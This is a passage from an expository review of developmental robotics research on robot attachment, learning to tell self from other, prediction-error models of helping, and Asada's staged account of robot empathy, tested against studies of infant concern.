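If arousal is below 0.4, the robot moves on. Between 0.4 and 0.6, it stays and learns. Above 0.6, it stops learning and looks around for a human. Seeing a face or being touched on the head gives it comfort. This comfort then shrinks by a factor β at every step of about 0.3 seconds.

Hiolle and colleagues made a "needy" robot with β = 0.7 and an "independent" one with β = 0.95. If comfort is 0.5 when the caregiver stops, it drops to 0.1 after about 1.5 seconds in the needy robot and 10 seconds in the independent one, so the needy robot has to call again much sooner.

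### Does care help the robot learn?

Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues compared two styles of care in an earlier experiment with Sony's Aibo, reported in *Eliciting caregiving behaviour in dyadic human-robot attachment-like interactions*. The experimenter either answered every call from the robot or stroked it a little at the start and then left it alone. Aibo explored a children's play mat for ten minutes at a time, ten times with each style. Its average error in recalling what it saw was 0.35 with the first style and 0.65 with the second.

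The neglected robot learned less because it spent so much time looking for someone instead of studying the mat, and what it saw as it moved its head gave it still more to learn. Hiolle and colleagues add that the result depends on networks that learn slowly and need repetition. So care was useful partly because the designers had made the robot stop studying the mat and call for someone when it was overwhelmed. A comparison with a robot that kept looking at the mat would have been informative.

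In the Nao experiment, an automatic caregiver answered every call after exactly one second. On a nearly empty table, the needy and independent robots explored at a similar pace, though the needy one received far more comfort. On a crowded table, the independent robot took 140 seconds to go through the setup twice and the needy one took 170. Hiolle and colleagues conclude that the independent robot explored more and the needy one learned more. They base the claim about learning on how long the needy robot stayed in front of new objects while its arousal came down, which is less direct than testing what it remembered.

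### Visitors at the Science Museum

A robot that calls for help benefits only if people respond. At the London Science Museum, 21 adults, 16 of them women, each spent three minutes with a needy Aibo and three with an independent one. Half met the needy robot first. The team told them that a baby robot was exploring with its caregiver's help, that it barked and looked around when overexcited, and that stroking it or showing it a face would calm it.

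On a five-point scale, visitors rated their enjoyment at 3.86 with the needy robot and 2.71 with the independent one. They also found the needy robot easier to interact with and less autonomous. The results for care are less clear. Willingness to assist averaged 3.57 for the needy robot and 3.00 for the independent one, a difference the original paper reported as significant. Hiolle (2015) reanalysed the data in the thesis *A Developmental Approach to the Study of Affective Bonds for Human-Robot Interaction*, using a test better suited to ratings, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.069). For the comfort that visitors actually gave, the paper found no significant difference in touch, while the thesis found that the needy robot received significantly more comfort (0.22 against 0.12, p = 0.02).

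An independent coder also counted gestures in 100 seconds of video per session. Visitors made an average of 11.1 affectionate gestures towards the needy robot and 8.6 towards the independent one. Negative gestures were rarer, averaging 0.85 and 1.89 respectively. Nearly all of the difference in negative gestures came from people holding the robot back or repositioning it, as one might expect with a robot that keeps turning away. Rough handling was about equally rare with both.

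Visitors may have liked the needy robot because it needed them, or just because it reacted to them. They rated its reactivity at 3.43, compared with 2.17 for the other robot. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it did not include a robot that reacted quickly but never asked for help. The visitors had also just heard how to comfort the robot, so some of their care was probably cooperation with the experimenters.

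### Adapting to the caregiver

The 2014 study also included a robot that adjusted its own β. The robot kept an estimate of its caregiver's responsiveness, which rose when comfort arrived during a search and fell when none came. A higher estimate lowered β, which made the robot needier. In five runs, an experimenter answered some calls and ignored others. In a typical run, the robot grew needier while the experimenter answered and more independent after the experimenter stopped.

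This is practical for a household robot, which should not keep pestering someone who is busy. But it is a strange model of attachment, because Bowlby's secure base is supposed to free an infant to explore, whereas here the comfort from each touch wears off sooner when care is reliable and lasts longer when the robot is neglected. Hiolle and colleagues do not regard either profile as better.

These robots need people around, which the infomax robot did not, and in the museum their behavior got people to look after them. But they don't respond to how people feel. Nao's face detector registers only whether a face is present, so the crying face of the boy with the scraped knee would calm the robot as much as a smiling one.

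## Learning to tell self from other, 2011 to 2019

A robot that becomes upset at the sight of a crying boy has emotional empathy only if it registers that the distress is the boy's. The drawn face in Osaka and the robot head in Cergy had no way to do this. From 2011, Yukie Nagai and colleagues at Osaka University studied the easier problem of how a robot could learn to tell its own movements from other people's. They proposed that infants cannot do this at first, and that the confusion is useful. An infant that mistakes its mother's waving arm for its own treats both movements as the same action, and can keep that connection after learning to tell the two arms apart.

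The connection matters because of mirror neurons, which neuroscientists found in the premotor cortex of macaques in the 1990s. These cells fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees someone else perform the same action. The brain must therefore match the sight of another's action with its own command for it, although the two actions look different to the monkey. It sees its own hand from above and close up, and the other's hand from the front, further away and attached to a body.

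A robot can find its own body in simpler ways. Stoytchev (2011), in *Self-detection in robots*, had a robot move at random and learn the typical delay between its commands and the movements it saw. Anything that moves with that delay after a command is probably part of the robot's body. But the robot can't learn from this that someone else's raised arm corresponds to raising its own.

### Starting with blurred vision

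*Emergence of mirror neuron system* (Nagai, Kawai and Asada, 2011) presents a model in which a robot learns while its vision gradually sharpens. A follow-up, *Perceptual Development Triggered by its Self-Organization in Cognitive Learning* (Kawai, Nagai and Asada, 2012), details the steps.

The robot begins with motor babbling, or random movement. It has six gestures: waving the right arm, the left arm or both, either vertically or horizontally. A person sitting opposite makes gestures from the same set.

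The robot's camera registers only motion, and a filter blurs this motion in direction, space and time. A movement contributes to the picture at a distance d from where it happened with the weight

exp(−½(d/σ)²), where σ = Z − (Z − 1)ψ

Z is the full range, which is 180 degrees for direction, the whole image or the whole recording. ψ is the maturity of the robot's vision, from 0 to 1. At ψ = 0, a movement at one edge of the image has 61 per cent as much weight at the opposite edge as where it happened. At ψ = 1, the blur covers about one degree, pixel or frame. The person responds two to three seconds after the robot moves, a delay the robot can barely detect when its vision is blurred. Kawai and colleagues cite evidence that five-month-old infants also have trouble telling a live picture of themselves from one delayed by two seconds.

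A clustering program then groups similar motions. While vision is blurred, the robot's vertical wave and the person's vertical wave fall into one cluster. When the robot sees a motion while carrying out a command, a Hebbian rule strengthens the link between that motion's cluster and the command. As vision sharpens, the cluster splits into one for the robot's wave and one for the person's. Each new cluster copies its links from the old clusters most similar to it, so the sight of the person's wave is already connected to the robot's command for waving.

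Suppose there are only two gestures, vertical and horizontal. The robot makes each one ten times. The person ignores what the robot does, and matches it half the time by chance. Every sighting adds 1 to the link between what the robot sees and its current command. During its ten vertical waves, the blurred robot sees its own vertical wave ten times and the person's five times, which makes 15. During its ten horizontal waves, it sees the person's vertical wave another five times. The links for a vertical wave are then as follows:

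| What the robot sees | Link to "vertical" command | Link to "horizontal" command |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred at first: its own vertical wave | 15 | 5 |
| Blurred at first: the person's vertical wave | 15 | 5 |
| Sharp from the start: its own vertical wave | 10 | 0 |
| Sharp from the start: the person's vertical wave | 5 | 5 |

The robot with sharp vision learns its own movements perfectly, but the person's wave activates both of the robot's commands equally. All the useful information comes from the robot's own movements, which always match its commands. Blurred vision lets the robot apply this information to the person's movements.

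The blur must not be too strong, because if vertical and horizontal waves also fell into one cluster, the robot would learn nothing. The correspondence can also fade. If the robot keeps learning with sharp vision while the person keeps ignoring it, each further round of twenty gestures adds 5 to both links for the person's wave. After ten rounds, the links are 65 and 55. Kawai and colleagues ended the learning soon after vision became fully sharp, so their experiment did not show whether the correspondence would last. In infants, it may last because caregivers often imitate them.

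### The robot that saw sharply from the start

Nagai (2012) reports in *A Developmental Origin of the Mirror Neuron System* that only the robot whose vision developed acquired the correspondence between self and other.

Kawai and colleagues repeated the comparison with M3-Neony, an infant-like humanoid, using 120 recorded sets of gestures. The person's gestures were random, as in the example. The team ran each condition twenty times and compared the average strength of the correct links, which connected the person's gestures to the matching commands, with that of the other links. When the robot had sharp vision from the start, it formed strong links only for its own gestures.

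The designers set in advance when vision would sharpen in the 2011 version, but in the 2012 version this depends on the robot's learning. Vision has 21 stages and moves up one when the number of clusters has stayed the same for n steps, so it stays blurred while the robot keeps discovering new kinds of motion. Setting n to 5, 10 or 20 produced a clear correspondence, while setting it to 2 worked less well.

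The team also tried fixed schedules lasting 300 steps. Increasing sharpness with the square or cube of time gave better results than increasing it in proportion to time or to its square root. Halfway through, the square and cube schedules had reached a ψ of 0.25 and 0.13, compared with 0.5 for the proportional schedule and 0.71 for the square root, so the better schedules kept the robot's vision poor for longer. The self-triggered robot learned the correspondence faster and more clearly than the robots on fixed schedules. A designer still had to choose n, and Kawai and colleagues suspect the best value is close to the number of gestures.

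These experiments support the claim that blurred vision helps when the person does not imitate the robot. With a person who always imitates, the sharp-sighted robot in the example would see the person's vertical wave only while making its own, and its links would be 10 and 0. Being imitated can therefore replace blurred vision, and infants have both. In *The Role of Temporal Variance in Motions*, Baraglia, Nagai and colleagues (2012) ran the algorithm on Affetto, a childlike robot driven by air pressure, with an experimenter who copied every gesture. Affetto formed good links, stronger than those of an electric robot, whose timing varied less. Variable timing made the robot's movements overlap more often with the experimenter's, which probably made them look more alike.

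### Reducing prediction error

Nagai later proposed, in *Predictive learning* (2019), that much of early development consists of reducing prediction error, and treated the emergence of the self-other distinction as one case of this principle. A predictor receives the current sensation and a copy of the motor command, and estimates the next of each. The infant can reduce the error by improving the predictor, or by acting so that the prediction comes true.

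As the predictor improves, the infant can recognise itself because its own hand produces almost no error. Other people remain moderately predictable, and a toy is more predictable while the infant is holding it. Later robots use the same idea. In *Building a robotic self*, a robot learns what its movements look like in a mirror and uses the prediction error to estimate the probability that it caused the movement it sees.

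Reducing error can also produce an order of development that nobody programmed. Nagai describes a simulated arm that learned to reach each of two targets by three paths. After 10,000 rounds of training it reached the right target but not by the right path, and after 200,000 it reproduced both. The network learned the target first because the target accounts for the largest error. Infants also often copy the goal of an action and ignore how the adult reached it.

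The infant can act to reduce prediction errors that other people cause. When it sees someone begin a familiar action, its predictor generates the next movement as though the infant were performing the action itself. If the infant makes that movement, it gets the result it predicted, and to an observer it appears to be imitating the other person.

The theory has trouble explaining why an infant would seek people out at all, since an empty room contains fewer surprises. Nagai's answer is that moderate errors motivate infants to learn more about others. But that is a preference for errors one can learn from, much like the curiosity rewards described earlier, and it is a separate assumption from the drive to reduce error. Nagai accepts that the theory may need reward and inhibition as well. It is also very broad. Nagai counts the Hebbian learning in the gesture robot as predictive learning because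 both pick up regularities, and on that definition it is hard to think of a learning rule that would count against the theory. (Nagai extends it to autism, as an unusual tolerance for prediction error.)

### Completing what someone else began

From about 14 months, infants will pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped and hand it back without being asked or rewarded. Baraglia, Nagai and Asada asked whether reducing prediction error could explain this.

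Baraglia (2016), in *Prediction Error Minimization for the Emergence of Prosocial Helping Behavior*, describes a robot that first practises actions by itself. It counts how often one movement follows another. If it has reached for a ball four times and grasped it three times, it expects a grasp after a reach with probability P = 0.75. It also records T, the average time that a reach takes. The same counts then apply when it watches a person. If the person reaches for the ball and nothing follows, the prediction error grows with the elapsed time t:

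PE = P(1 − e^(−(t − T))), for t > T

When the reach has lasted one second longer than usual, PE is 0.75 × 0.63 = 0.47. The robot carries out the predicted movement itself once PE exceeds 60 per cent of P, or 0.45 in this case.

Because the threshold is a fraction of P, P cancels out. With time measured in seconds, the robot steps in 0.92 seconds after the expected moment, whether its prediction is almost certain or only slightly more likely than the alternatives. An earlier version, described in *Prediction Error Minimization for Emergence of Altruistic Behavior* (Baraglia, Nagai and Asada, 2014), used a fixed threshold of 0.6 and reduced PE for movements the robot had rarely observed, so the robot never acted on a prediction with a probability below 0.6.

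The 2014 version was a simulation with 14 actions, such as carrying a ball to a box. After observing four of these actions once each, the system acted in 9.5 per cent of the cases in which someone failed, and never helped. After observing all 14 actions four times each, it acted in 54.8 per cent of cases and helped in 19 per cent, or about a third of the times it acted. The prediction was sometimes wrong, but in about three quarters of the failures the predicted movement was not the one that would have helped.

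For example, suppose a person reaches for a mug but cannot get to it. The robot predicts a grasp, so it grasps the mug itself. This reduces its prediction error even though the person still doesn't have the mug.

Baraglia then tested the model on iCub, a child-sized humanoid, with five people over ten trials. The robot had learned to push a toy car and to cover a marker with its hand. When a person reached for the car but did not push it, the robot pushed it in 80 per cent of trials. It covered the marker in all of them, and began to move about five seconds after recognising the person's reach. It did nothing when someone reached for the marker as if to push it, because its own attempts to push the marker had had no effect.

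The success rates are much higher than in the simulation, partly because these tasks avoid the problem with the mug. If the aim is for the car to move, it doesn't matter who moves it. Nagai acknowledges that if a person tried to pull the car towards himself, the robot would pull it towards itself.

In *State Prediction for Development of Helping Behavior in Robots*, Baraglia, Nagai and Asada (2015) tried predicting the resulting state instead of the next movement. This should work for a car that has to move or a box that has to be open, but it is less clear that it would work for the mug. If the robot does not distinguish itself from the person, the predicted state is just "mug in hand", which the robot could satisfy by holding the mug itself. Handing over out-of-reach objects is one of the first ways infants help, and here it seems to require the distinction between self and other that the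 model leaves out.

A robot that waits for someone to fail may not be the most useful helper. Baraglia had 18 people arrange objects on a tray with a robot that either helped whenever it could, helped when its prediction error was high, or waited for a request. The robot performed best when it helped whenever it could, and people preferred being in control to having it react to prediction error.

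### Whether this counts as helping

*Emergence of Self Awareness in Robots Based on Predictive Learning* (Nagai, 2015) describes psychologists' two main explanations of why infants help. According to the emotion-sharing account, infants understand that the other person has needs and feel concern. According to the goal-alignment account, they recognise what the person is trying to do and take over the goal as if it were their own. Baraglia's robot implements goal alignment. Baraglia says that the robot has no intention to help and that its help is a by-product.

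Baraglia and colleagues cite two studies in favour of goal alignment. In one, 18-month-olds helped a ball-like object reach its goal. In the other, some autistic children handed over objects almost as readily as other children. These findings suggest that infants can help without matching another's body or feelings. They don't rule out that infants help out of concern, because infants who follow the "gaze" of a responsive box might also think that a ball wants something.

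Baraglia also argues that infants begin to help before they can distinguish their own mental states from other people's. But infants comfort their mothers at nine months, and in Nagai's own theory they learn to tell their movements from others' by how predictable the movements are, which presumably happens well before 14 months. If helping depended on confusing oneself with the other person, it should become rarer as the confusion clears up, but infants help and comfort more during the second year. Growing experience could hide such a decline, since the simulated robot helped more as it learned more actions. Even so, an older child who knows that a goal is someone else's still needs a reason to pursue it.

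The robot's behaviour benefits people only when their goals are good for them. If it watched a toddler try and fail to open a bottle of bleach, it would open the bottle. In the experiments, the robot could also only complete the action or do nothing. Looking away would presumably have removed the error too, with less effort than pushing a car.

The boy with the scraped knee is not trying to do anything that the robot could finish. If the robot had learned that people who fall get up again, its prediction error would rise while he stayed on the ground, but the movement it predicts is standing up, and the robot is already standing. By the test of whether another's welfare guides what the robot does, acting to reduce prediction error is not sympathy. It is still a useful part of helping, because a robot that cared about the boy would also have to work out what he was trying to do.

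### The dispute over mirror neurons

These models rely on links between seeing an action and doing it, and psychologists disagree about where the links come from. Andrew Meltzoff argues that infants are born with a common code for actions they see and actions they feel themselves make. On this "like me" view, an infant recognises that other people act as it does, then assumes they have similar experiences.

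Cecilia Heyes argues that ordinary associative learning is enough to produce mirror neurons. According to *Where do mirror neurons come from?*, the cells that respond to the sight of an action have no systematic connection at first to the cells that produce it. When a child repeatedly sees and performs the same action at about the same time, for instance by watching its own hand, the connections strengthen until the sight alone activates the motor cells. If that is right, different training should produce different links. Heyes and colleagues had adults practise moving their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. Afterwards, the sight of a moving index finger primed the muscles of the little finger. This shows that learning can change the links in adults, but not whether infants start with any.

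Christian Keysers and Valeria Gazzola also think that the links are learned, but they pay closer attention to timing. Connections between brain cells grow stronger mainly when one cell fires just before the other. The brain sees a movement a fraction of a second after commanding it. By the time a child sees its hand reaching, its motor cells are already sending the command to grasp, so the sight of a reach becomes linked to the command for a grasp. Mirror neurons that form this way predict the next movement. Baraglia's robot also predicts the next movement, but does so by counting.

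Nagai presents the blurred-vision model as a bridge between Heyes and Meltzoff, since the robot learns the correspondence after birth but uses a similarity between self and other. I think it is much closer to Heyes, because the robot has no inborn code for matching what it sees with what it does. Any associative account like Heyes's has to explain why the sight of another's hand activates the cells that learned from one's own, and *Imitation learning based on an intrinsic motivation mechanism for efficient coding* gives immature vision as a possible reason.

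The main evidence for such a code comes from newborns. In 1977, Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that infants two to three weeks old stick out their tongues at an adult who does the same. Blurred vision cannot explain this, because infants do not see their own faces. But the finding is too uncertain to support an inborn matching system. In 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants four times in their first nine weeks and found that they did not reliably imitate any of eleven models. Meltzoff and colleagues reanalysed the data and argued that the infants did imitate tongue protrusion. A 2021 meta-analysis by Jacqueline Davis and colleagues found a positive effect on average, but the results depended on which research group had done the study. Infants also stick out their tongues when something merely interests them.

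Gregory Hickok disputes the view, held by many researchers, that mirror neurons let us understand an action by activating our own command for it. He points out that some people with brain damage can no longer produce speech but still understand it, and that we understand actions we could never perform, such as a dog's bark. Mirror neurons may instead help us choose our own response to what we see. Infants, however, begin to predict where a grasping hand is going at about the age when they can grasp things themselves. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that doing something helps us predict it. Baraglia's robot shows that a machine can predict people's actions from its own experience, but this isn't evidence against Hickok, because a machine could also learn to predict them by watching, as the 2014 version did.

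### From shared actions to shared feelings

Asada assumed that sharing actions leads to sharing feelings. For instance, a child copies someone's smile and then feels some of the pleasure that usually goes with smiling, which is a form of emotional contagion. There is some evidence that smiling can produce the feeling. In an experiment with nearly 4,000 people that Nicholas Coles and colleagues published in 2022, adults who posed a smile felt slightly happier, but the effect was much too small to explain why another person's grief can ruin a whole day.

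The gesture robot had no internal state, so its mirror links could not convey feeling. A designer could add a link from each command to the robot's pleasure and arousal. If the robot usually waved both arms when it was pleased, seeing a person wave would then activate its own waving command, which would raise its pleasure. But people also wave their arms when they are drowning, so the robot could respond with the wrong feeling. Sharing an action conveys a feeling only if the action is specific to that feeling, which is true of some facial expressions but few arm movements.

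This model is least useful for faces, however, because a robot that never sees its own face cannot confuse it with another's. The robot would need a mirror or a caregiver who copies its expressions, and with such a caregiver it doesn't need shared actions. Watanabe's drawn face learned to link the sight of a smile directly to pleasure, without first activating a command to smile, and MEI did much the same with voices. Sharing actions is therefore one possible route to contagion, but in robots it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

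Prediction error might be more useful for the other part of emotional empathy, knowing whose feeling it is. MEI could in principle have attributed its distress to someone else after checking that its own battery and motors were fine. A robot that learned to predict its own pleasure and arousal could extend this check to anything that usually affects those feelings, because distress that its own situation didn't explain would produce a large error. The Osaka robots described here predicted movements and objects, and had no feelings to predict.

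## The plan for stages from contagion to sympathy, 2012 to 2015

By 2012 the Osaka group had a model that linked faces to feelings but did not distinguish the robot's feelings from another person's. It also had a model that linked other people's gestures to the robot's own but did not include feelings. Asada and colleagues therefore proposed to put both into the childlike robot Affetto and see whether it would share feelings once it could tell self from other. They also hoped to give a robot a concept of pain beyond a sensor signal.

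Over the next two years, Asada turned this proposal into a sequence of steps. This approach, called developmental staging, arranges learning so that a robot acquires abilities in a set order, each building on the last. Asada's first version, in *Affective Developmental Robotics*, had six steps, and the journal article that followed had seven. The steps begin with a robot that cannot tell itself from its surroundings and end with one that can enjoy a rival's misfortune.

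### De Waal's Russian doll

Asada took the outline from the primatologist Frans de Waal. In *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism*, de Waal (2008) compares empathy to a Russian doll. The core is a perception-action mechanism. When an animal attends to another's state, its brain automatically activates its own representations of similar states, which produces emotional contagion. The next layer is sympathetic concern, in which the animal also assesses the other's situation and tries to improve it. The outermost layer is perspective-taking, in which the animal works out what the other specifically needs.

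De Waal gives examples of each from primates. When an infant rhesus monkey screams after a punishment, other infants may embrace it or even pile on top of it, apparently to calm themselves. A chimpanzee will put an arm around the loser of a fight, which de Waal counts as concern. Researchers have often seen such consolation in apes, but they looked for it in monkeys and found none. Even macaque mothers did not comfort their young after a fight. Orangutan mothers go further and respond to a youngster's particular problem. When it is stuck in a tree, the mother sways her own tree towards it and makes a bridge with her body.

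The inner layers stay active inside the outer ones. The orangutan mother still catches some of her youngster's distress, and this moves her to act. De Waal argues that without this emotional engagement, perspective-taking would be cold and could lead to torture as easily as to helping. He also argues that altruism requires an orientation towards the other as well as shared feeling.

Asada made two changes to this model. De Waal's layers describe evolution, and Asada used them as an order of development, provided that a growing child repeats the evolutionary history of its species. Biologists no longer accept that as a general rule. Asada also placed sympathy after both emotional and cognitive empathy. De Waal puts concern before perspective-taking, so an animal can be concerned without understanding what the other needs. In one study, for example, pet dogs and cats put their heads in the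 laps of people who were pretending to be distressed.

### The seven steps

Asada did not apply the steps to a single example, but one can follow the boy with the scraped knee through them.

| Step | What is new | How the robot reacts to the boy's crying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet: it does not distinguish itself from anything else | It becomes upset |
| 2 | It distinguishes its own body from other things | It becomes upset, and registers that the noise comes from outside |
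| 3 | It is aware of itself | It also registers that it is upset |
| 4 | It distinguishes itself fully from other people | It shares the boy's distress, attributes it to him and can work out the cause |
| 5 | It can inhibit a shared feeling | It feels sorry for him without being distressed itself |
| 6 | It can observe itself as if it were someone else | It imagines itself with a scraped knee, and its own feeling can differ from that of the self it imagines |
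| 7 | It divides people into groups | It feels sorry for a boy from its own group, but may be pleased if he belongs to a rival one |

In the first four steps, which cover contagion, emotional empathy and cognitive empathy, the robot's feeling matches the boy's. From the fifth step on, the two can differ. Asada distinguishes sympathy, which depends more on emotional empathy, from compassion, which depends more on cognitive empathy, but considers the difference modest.

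Asada illustrates the sixth step with people who enjoy sad music. He proposes that the listener has an observed self, which perceives the music as sad, and an observing self, which feels pleasure. But a listener may just recognise that the music is sad, as one recognises that a painting is mostly blue. This would not require a second self, and a robot could do it at any step.

The seventh step allows envy and schadenfreude, which is pleasure at someone else's misfortune. Asada treats these as more developed than sympathy because he thinks they need the most control, since the observer first catches the other's feeling and then replaces it with the opposite one.

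The order of the later steps is not settled. In the 2015 article, regulating a shared feeling comes before observing oneself as another. Asada's *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots* (2019) lists self-observation fifth and emotion regulation sixth. Anyone building the robot would need to know which step depends on the other.

### Entrainment, inhibition and switching

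Asada proposes that one mechanism, entrainment, underlies all the steps. Entrainment happens when a rhythm adjusts to another rhythm, as when people walking together fall into step. Asada describes it in words and diagrams. The simplest standard equation for it is

dφ/dt = Δω − K sin φ

where φ is how far one rhythm is ahead of the other within the cycle, Δω is the difference between their natural speeds, and K is the strength of the coupling.

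If an infant bangs a spoon once a second while its mother claps 1.2 times a second, Δω is 2π × 0.2, or about 1.26 radians per second. If K is 2.5, φ settles at about 30 degrees, where sin φ is about 0.5. The infant has sped up to the mother's rate and bangs a twelfth of a cycle after each clap. If K is 1, the coupling is too weak and the rhythms keep drifting past each other.

In Asada's first stage, the infant synchronises with objects, for example by beating or knocking on them. In the second, it synchronises with a caregiver and learns to take turns, as in throwing and catching a ball. The two partners act half a cycle apart because each has to hold back while the other acts. The infant learns when to hold back by detecting this difference in timing. The caregiver also gradually helps less with the infant's actions, which is partly why the infant comes to treat the caregiver's actions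 as someone else's.

In the third stage, the infant becomes able to switch from synchronising with one person to synchronising with another, because the first has left or the second has caught its attention. It can also synchronise with something imaginary, such as a toy telephone in a pretend conversation.

Asada expects inhibition and switching to emerge from the earlier stages without a designer adding them, but does not explain how. In the equation, turn-taking needs a negative K. When the natural speeds are equal, a positive K pulls φ to 0 and a negative K pushes it to 180 degrees. The equation has no rule for changing the sign of K, so a working model would need one, perhaps a reward for smooth turn-taking.

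The plan then extends this mechanism from rhythms to feelings. Contagion is simple synchronisation, empathy is a more complicated kind, and sympathy requires the robot to inhibit synchronisation. When the boy cries, the robot first shares his distress. It then regulates its emotion, holding that distress back and switching to a different feeling of its own.

### Which steps had a working model

Asada matched existing robots and simulations to the steps. The earliest in the sequence is Mori and Kuniyoshi's simulated fetus, which had 198 muscles and 198 neural oscillators (simulated groups of nerve cells that produce rhythms). The muscles and oscillators interacted with a simulated womb or, after birth, with the ground. Asada expects such interactions to produce ordered movements and, eventually, the bodily resonance with others that mimicry needs.

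The blurred-vision model takes the robot from the first step to somewhere between the second and third, though Asada acknowledges that it models imitation, not empathy. Watanabe's drawn face is meant to cover the change from contagion to emotional empathy, but it could not attribute the emotions it picked up.

For cognitive empathy, Asada could cite only partial models. Between 18 and 24 months, children begin to understand that another person may not see what they see. A robot could calculate the other's view from exact distances and angles, but Asada doubts that toddlers do this. Takahashi, Tamura and colleagues (2010) instead had a robot interpret others' behavior using values it had already learned by reinforcement. For example, the robot might have learned how valuable each position is for fetching a ball and for reaching a door. If a person's movements raise the ball value from 0.3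 to 0.8 and lower the door value, the person is probably after the ball. The method can identify a goal without reconstructing exactly what the person sees. It could help a robot infer that the boy is trying to get to his mother, but not that he is embarrassed.

Asada cites psychology and brain research for sympathy, self-observation and group feeling, but no robot. In the article, Asada writes that a computational model that explains the whole process "does not yet exist". A companion review, Asada (2014), focused on contagion, mimicry, and emotional and cognitive empathy, which all belong to the first four steps.

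Asada's *Artificial Pain* later added more studies to the diagram, including the relatedness model and a neural network that estimated people's emotions and generated expressions, but neither of these gave a robot sympathy. Asada also described how a robot that shared another's pain might act to reduce it, but called the generation of moral behaviour "the story of fantasy".

### Testing the order against infants

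Asada's order closely resembles Martin Hoffman's stages of empathic distress in children, which begin with the contagious crying of newborns. Towards the end of the first year, an infant who sees another child fall may seek comfort for itself. Early in the second year, the child tries to help but offers something it finds comforting itself, such as its own teddy bear. Later it understands that the other child has different needs and fetches that child's bear. Older children can also feel for people whose lives are generally hard, even if they are not distressed at the moment.

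*Empathy development from 8 to 16 months* (Roth-Hanania, Davidov and Zahn-Waxler, 2011) tested the claim that concern begins only in the second year. The researchers observed 37 infants while their mothers pretended to be hurt and while the infants watched a video of another infant crying. The infants already showed modest concern before their first birthday, and it grew gradually, but they rarely helped in the first year.

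Davidov, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues, in *Concern for Others in the First Year of Life*, then rejected the older view's assumptions that young infants cannot tell self from other, cannot feel concern, and become upset because they mistake another's distress for their own. They argue that concern needs only an implicit self-other distinction, which infants have long before they recognise themselves in a mirror. In their view, whether an infant shows concern or distress depends on how well it regulates its arousal.

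Davidov's study of 165 infants provides the most detailed figures. Coders rated concern and self-distress from 0 to 3.

| Age | Concern | Self-distress | Infants who tried to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.63 | 0.23 | none |
| 6 months | 1.02 | 0.20 | none |
| 12 months | 1.10 | 0.29 | 14% |
| 18 months | 1.29 | 0.22 | 41% |

During neutral scenes, the infants' concern averaged 0.25 at three months and 0.27 at six months. A coder who saw only their faces and bodies, and did not know which scene the infants were watching, also rated concern much higher during the distress scenes.

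If infants went through a stage of contagion before developing concern, self-distress should start high and fall. It was low throughout, and at three and six months it was no higher than in the neutral scenes. About two thirds of the three-month-olds showed none. Paulus and colleagues' objection that a furrowed brow may mean surprise does not affect this finding, because crying and whimpering are much harder to misread. The finding also fits poorly with de Waal and Asada's view that the rest of empathy builds on contagion. But the infants may have caught a feeling too weak to show, or adults pretending to be hurt may be less contagious than the real cries that make newborns cry.

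Other evidence fits the older order better. Paulus and colleagues found that children's concern in the second year was related to whether they recognised themselves in a mirror. De Waal cites earlier studies that found this relation even after controlling for age. He adds that apes, dolphins and elephants, the animals with the most striking reports of consolation and targeted help, also recognise themselves in mirrors. These are correlations, so a third ability could explain both self-recognition and concern. Paulus and colleagues also describe a study by Ruffman and others in which even two-year-olds reacted to videos of crying babies much as they did to white noise, with a similar balance of happy and sad expressions. This suggests that a child's reaction to crying may be just a dislike of the sound.

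It is unclear when concern begins in infants. Researchers in Uganda and Britain saw nine-month-olds comforting others, which makes it hard to argue that concern always requires mirror self-recognition. A robot might therefore be able to develop sympathy before the fourth step, starting with a rough self-other distinction, such as one based on whether it predicted a movement.

Both sides in this dispute agree with Asada that regulation matters. Paulus and colleagues mention a study in which infants who had strong negative reactions at nine months showed more empathy at 18 months if they had learned to regulate themselves in the meantime.

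### Why concern and not schadenfreude?

Regulation can keep distress from crowding out concern, but it does not explain where the concern comes from. Suppose the robot's feeling s is a mixture of the boy's feeling o and a feeling t that regulation aims for:

s = h·o + (1 − h)·t

Here h is the share of the boy's feeling that the robot lets through. As before, the boy is at (−0.8, 0.8) on the plane of pleasure and arousal. With h = 0.2, three possible aims give these results:

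| What regulation aims for | t | Resulting state s |
|---|---|---|
| Mild sorrow | (−0.3, 0.3) | (−0.40, 0.40) |
| A neutral state | (0, 0) | (−0.16, 0.16) |
| Pleasure | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.32, 0.48) |

These could be the states of a sympathetic robot, an indifferent one and a gloating one. All three distinguish themselves from the boy equally well and inhibit his distress equally strongly. They differ only in t, and Asada's fifth step gives no rule for choosing t. Asada writes that we switch our emotional state "in order to sympathize", which assumes that we want to sympathize.

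The entrainment equation does not provide the missing rule. A negative K drives two rhythms into opposite phases, as turn-taking requires. If feelings worked the same way, the robot would move towards (0.8, −0.8), the opposite of the boy's state, and become pleased and relaxed because he was upset.

Even the right t would not be enough to show concern, since (−0.40, 0.40) could also describe a robot that finds the noise mildly annoying. Concern includes wanting the boy's pain to stop. Outward expressions can also mislead. In Davidov's study, 69 per cent of the three-month-olds smiled at least once while someone else was in distress. Many of these smiles seemed to be attempts to engage the distressed person, and infants who smiled this way tended to show at least as much concern as the others.

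In a related distinction, Heyes separates empathy from compassion, envy, schadenfreude and sadism because only empathy involves matching another's feeling. Once regulation has removed the match, a different criterion is needed to separate compassion from schadenfreude.

In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Batson argues that in everyday life, empathic concern arises when someone perceives that another person is in need and values that person's welfare for its own sake. The first four steps could help a robot perceive the boy's need, but none of the seven makes it value his welfare. Batson also denies that concern comes from seeing the other as similar to oneself, so on his account, the correspondence that the gesture robot learned between its own actions and a person's would not supply what is missing.

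One reply, suggested by de Waal's model, is that some of the boy's distress still reaches the robot, so the robot will feel better if he recovers. But the robot can feel better more easily through regulation, by lowering h, and it doesn't have to leave the playground to do so. If it only wants to end its own distress, it has less reason to help the better it regulates.

Another possible reply is that the choice depends on the seventh step, when the robot feels sorry for members of its own group and pleased by rivals' misfortunes. This might explain why the same person can show sympathy one day and schadenfreude the next. But the robot would still need a reason to care about its own group and a way to decide who belongs to it. Sympathy also appears two steps before groups in Asada's order.

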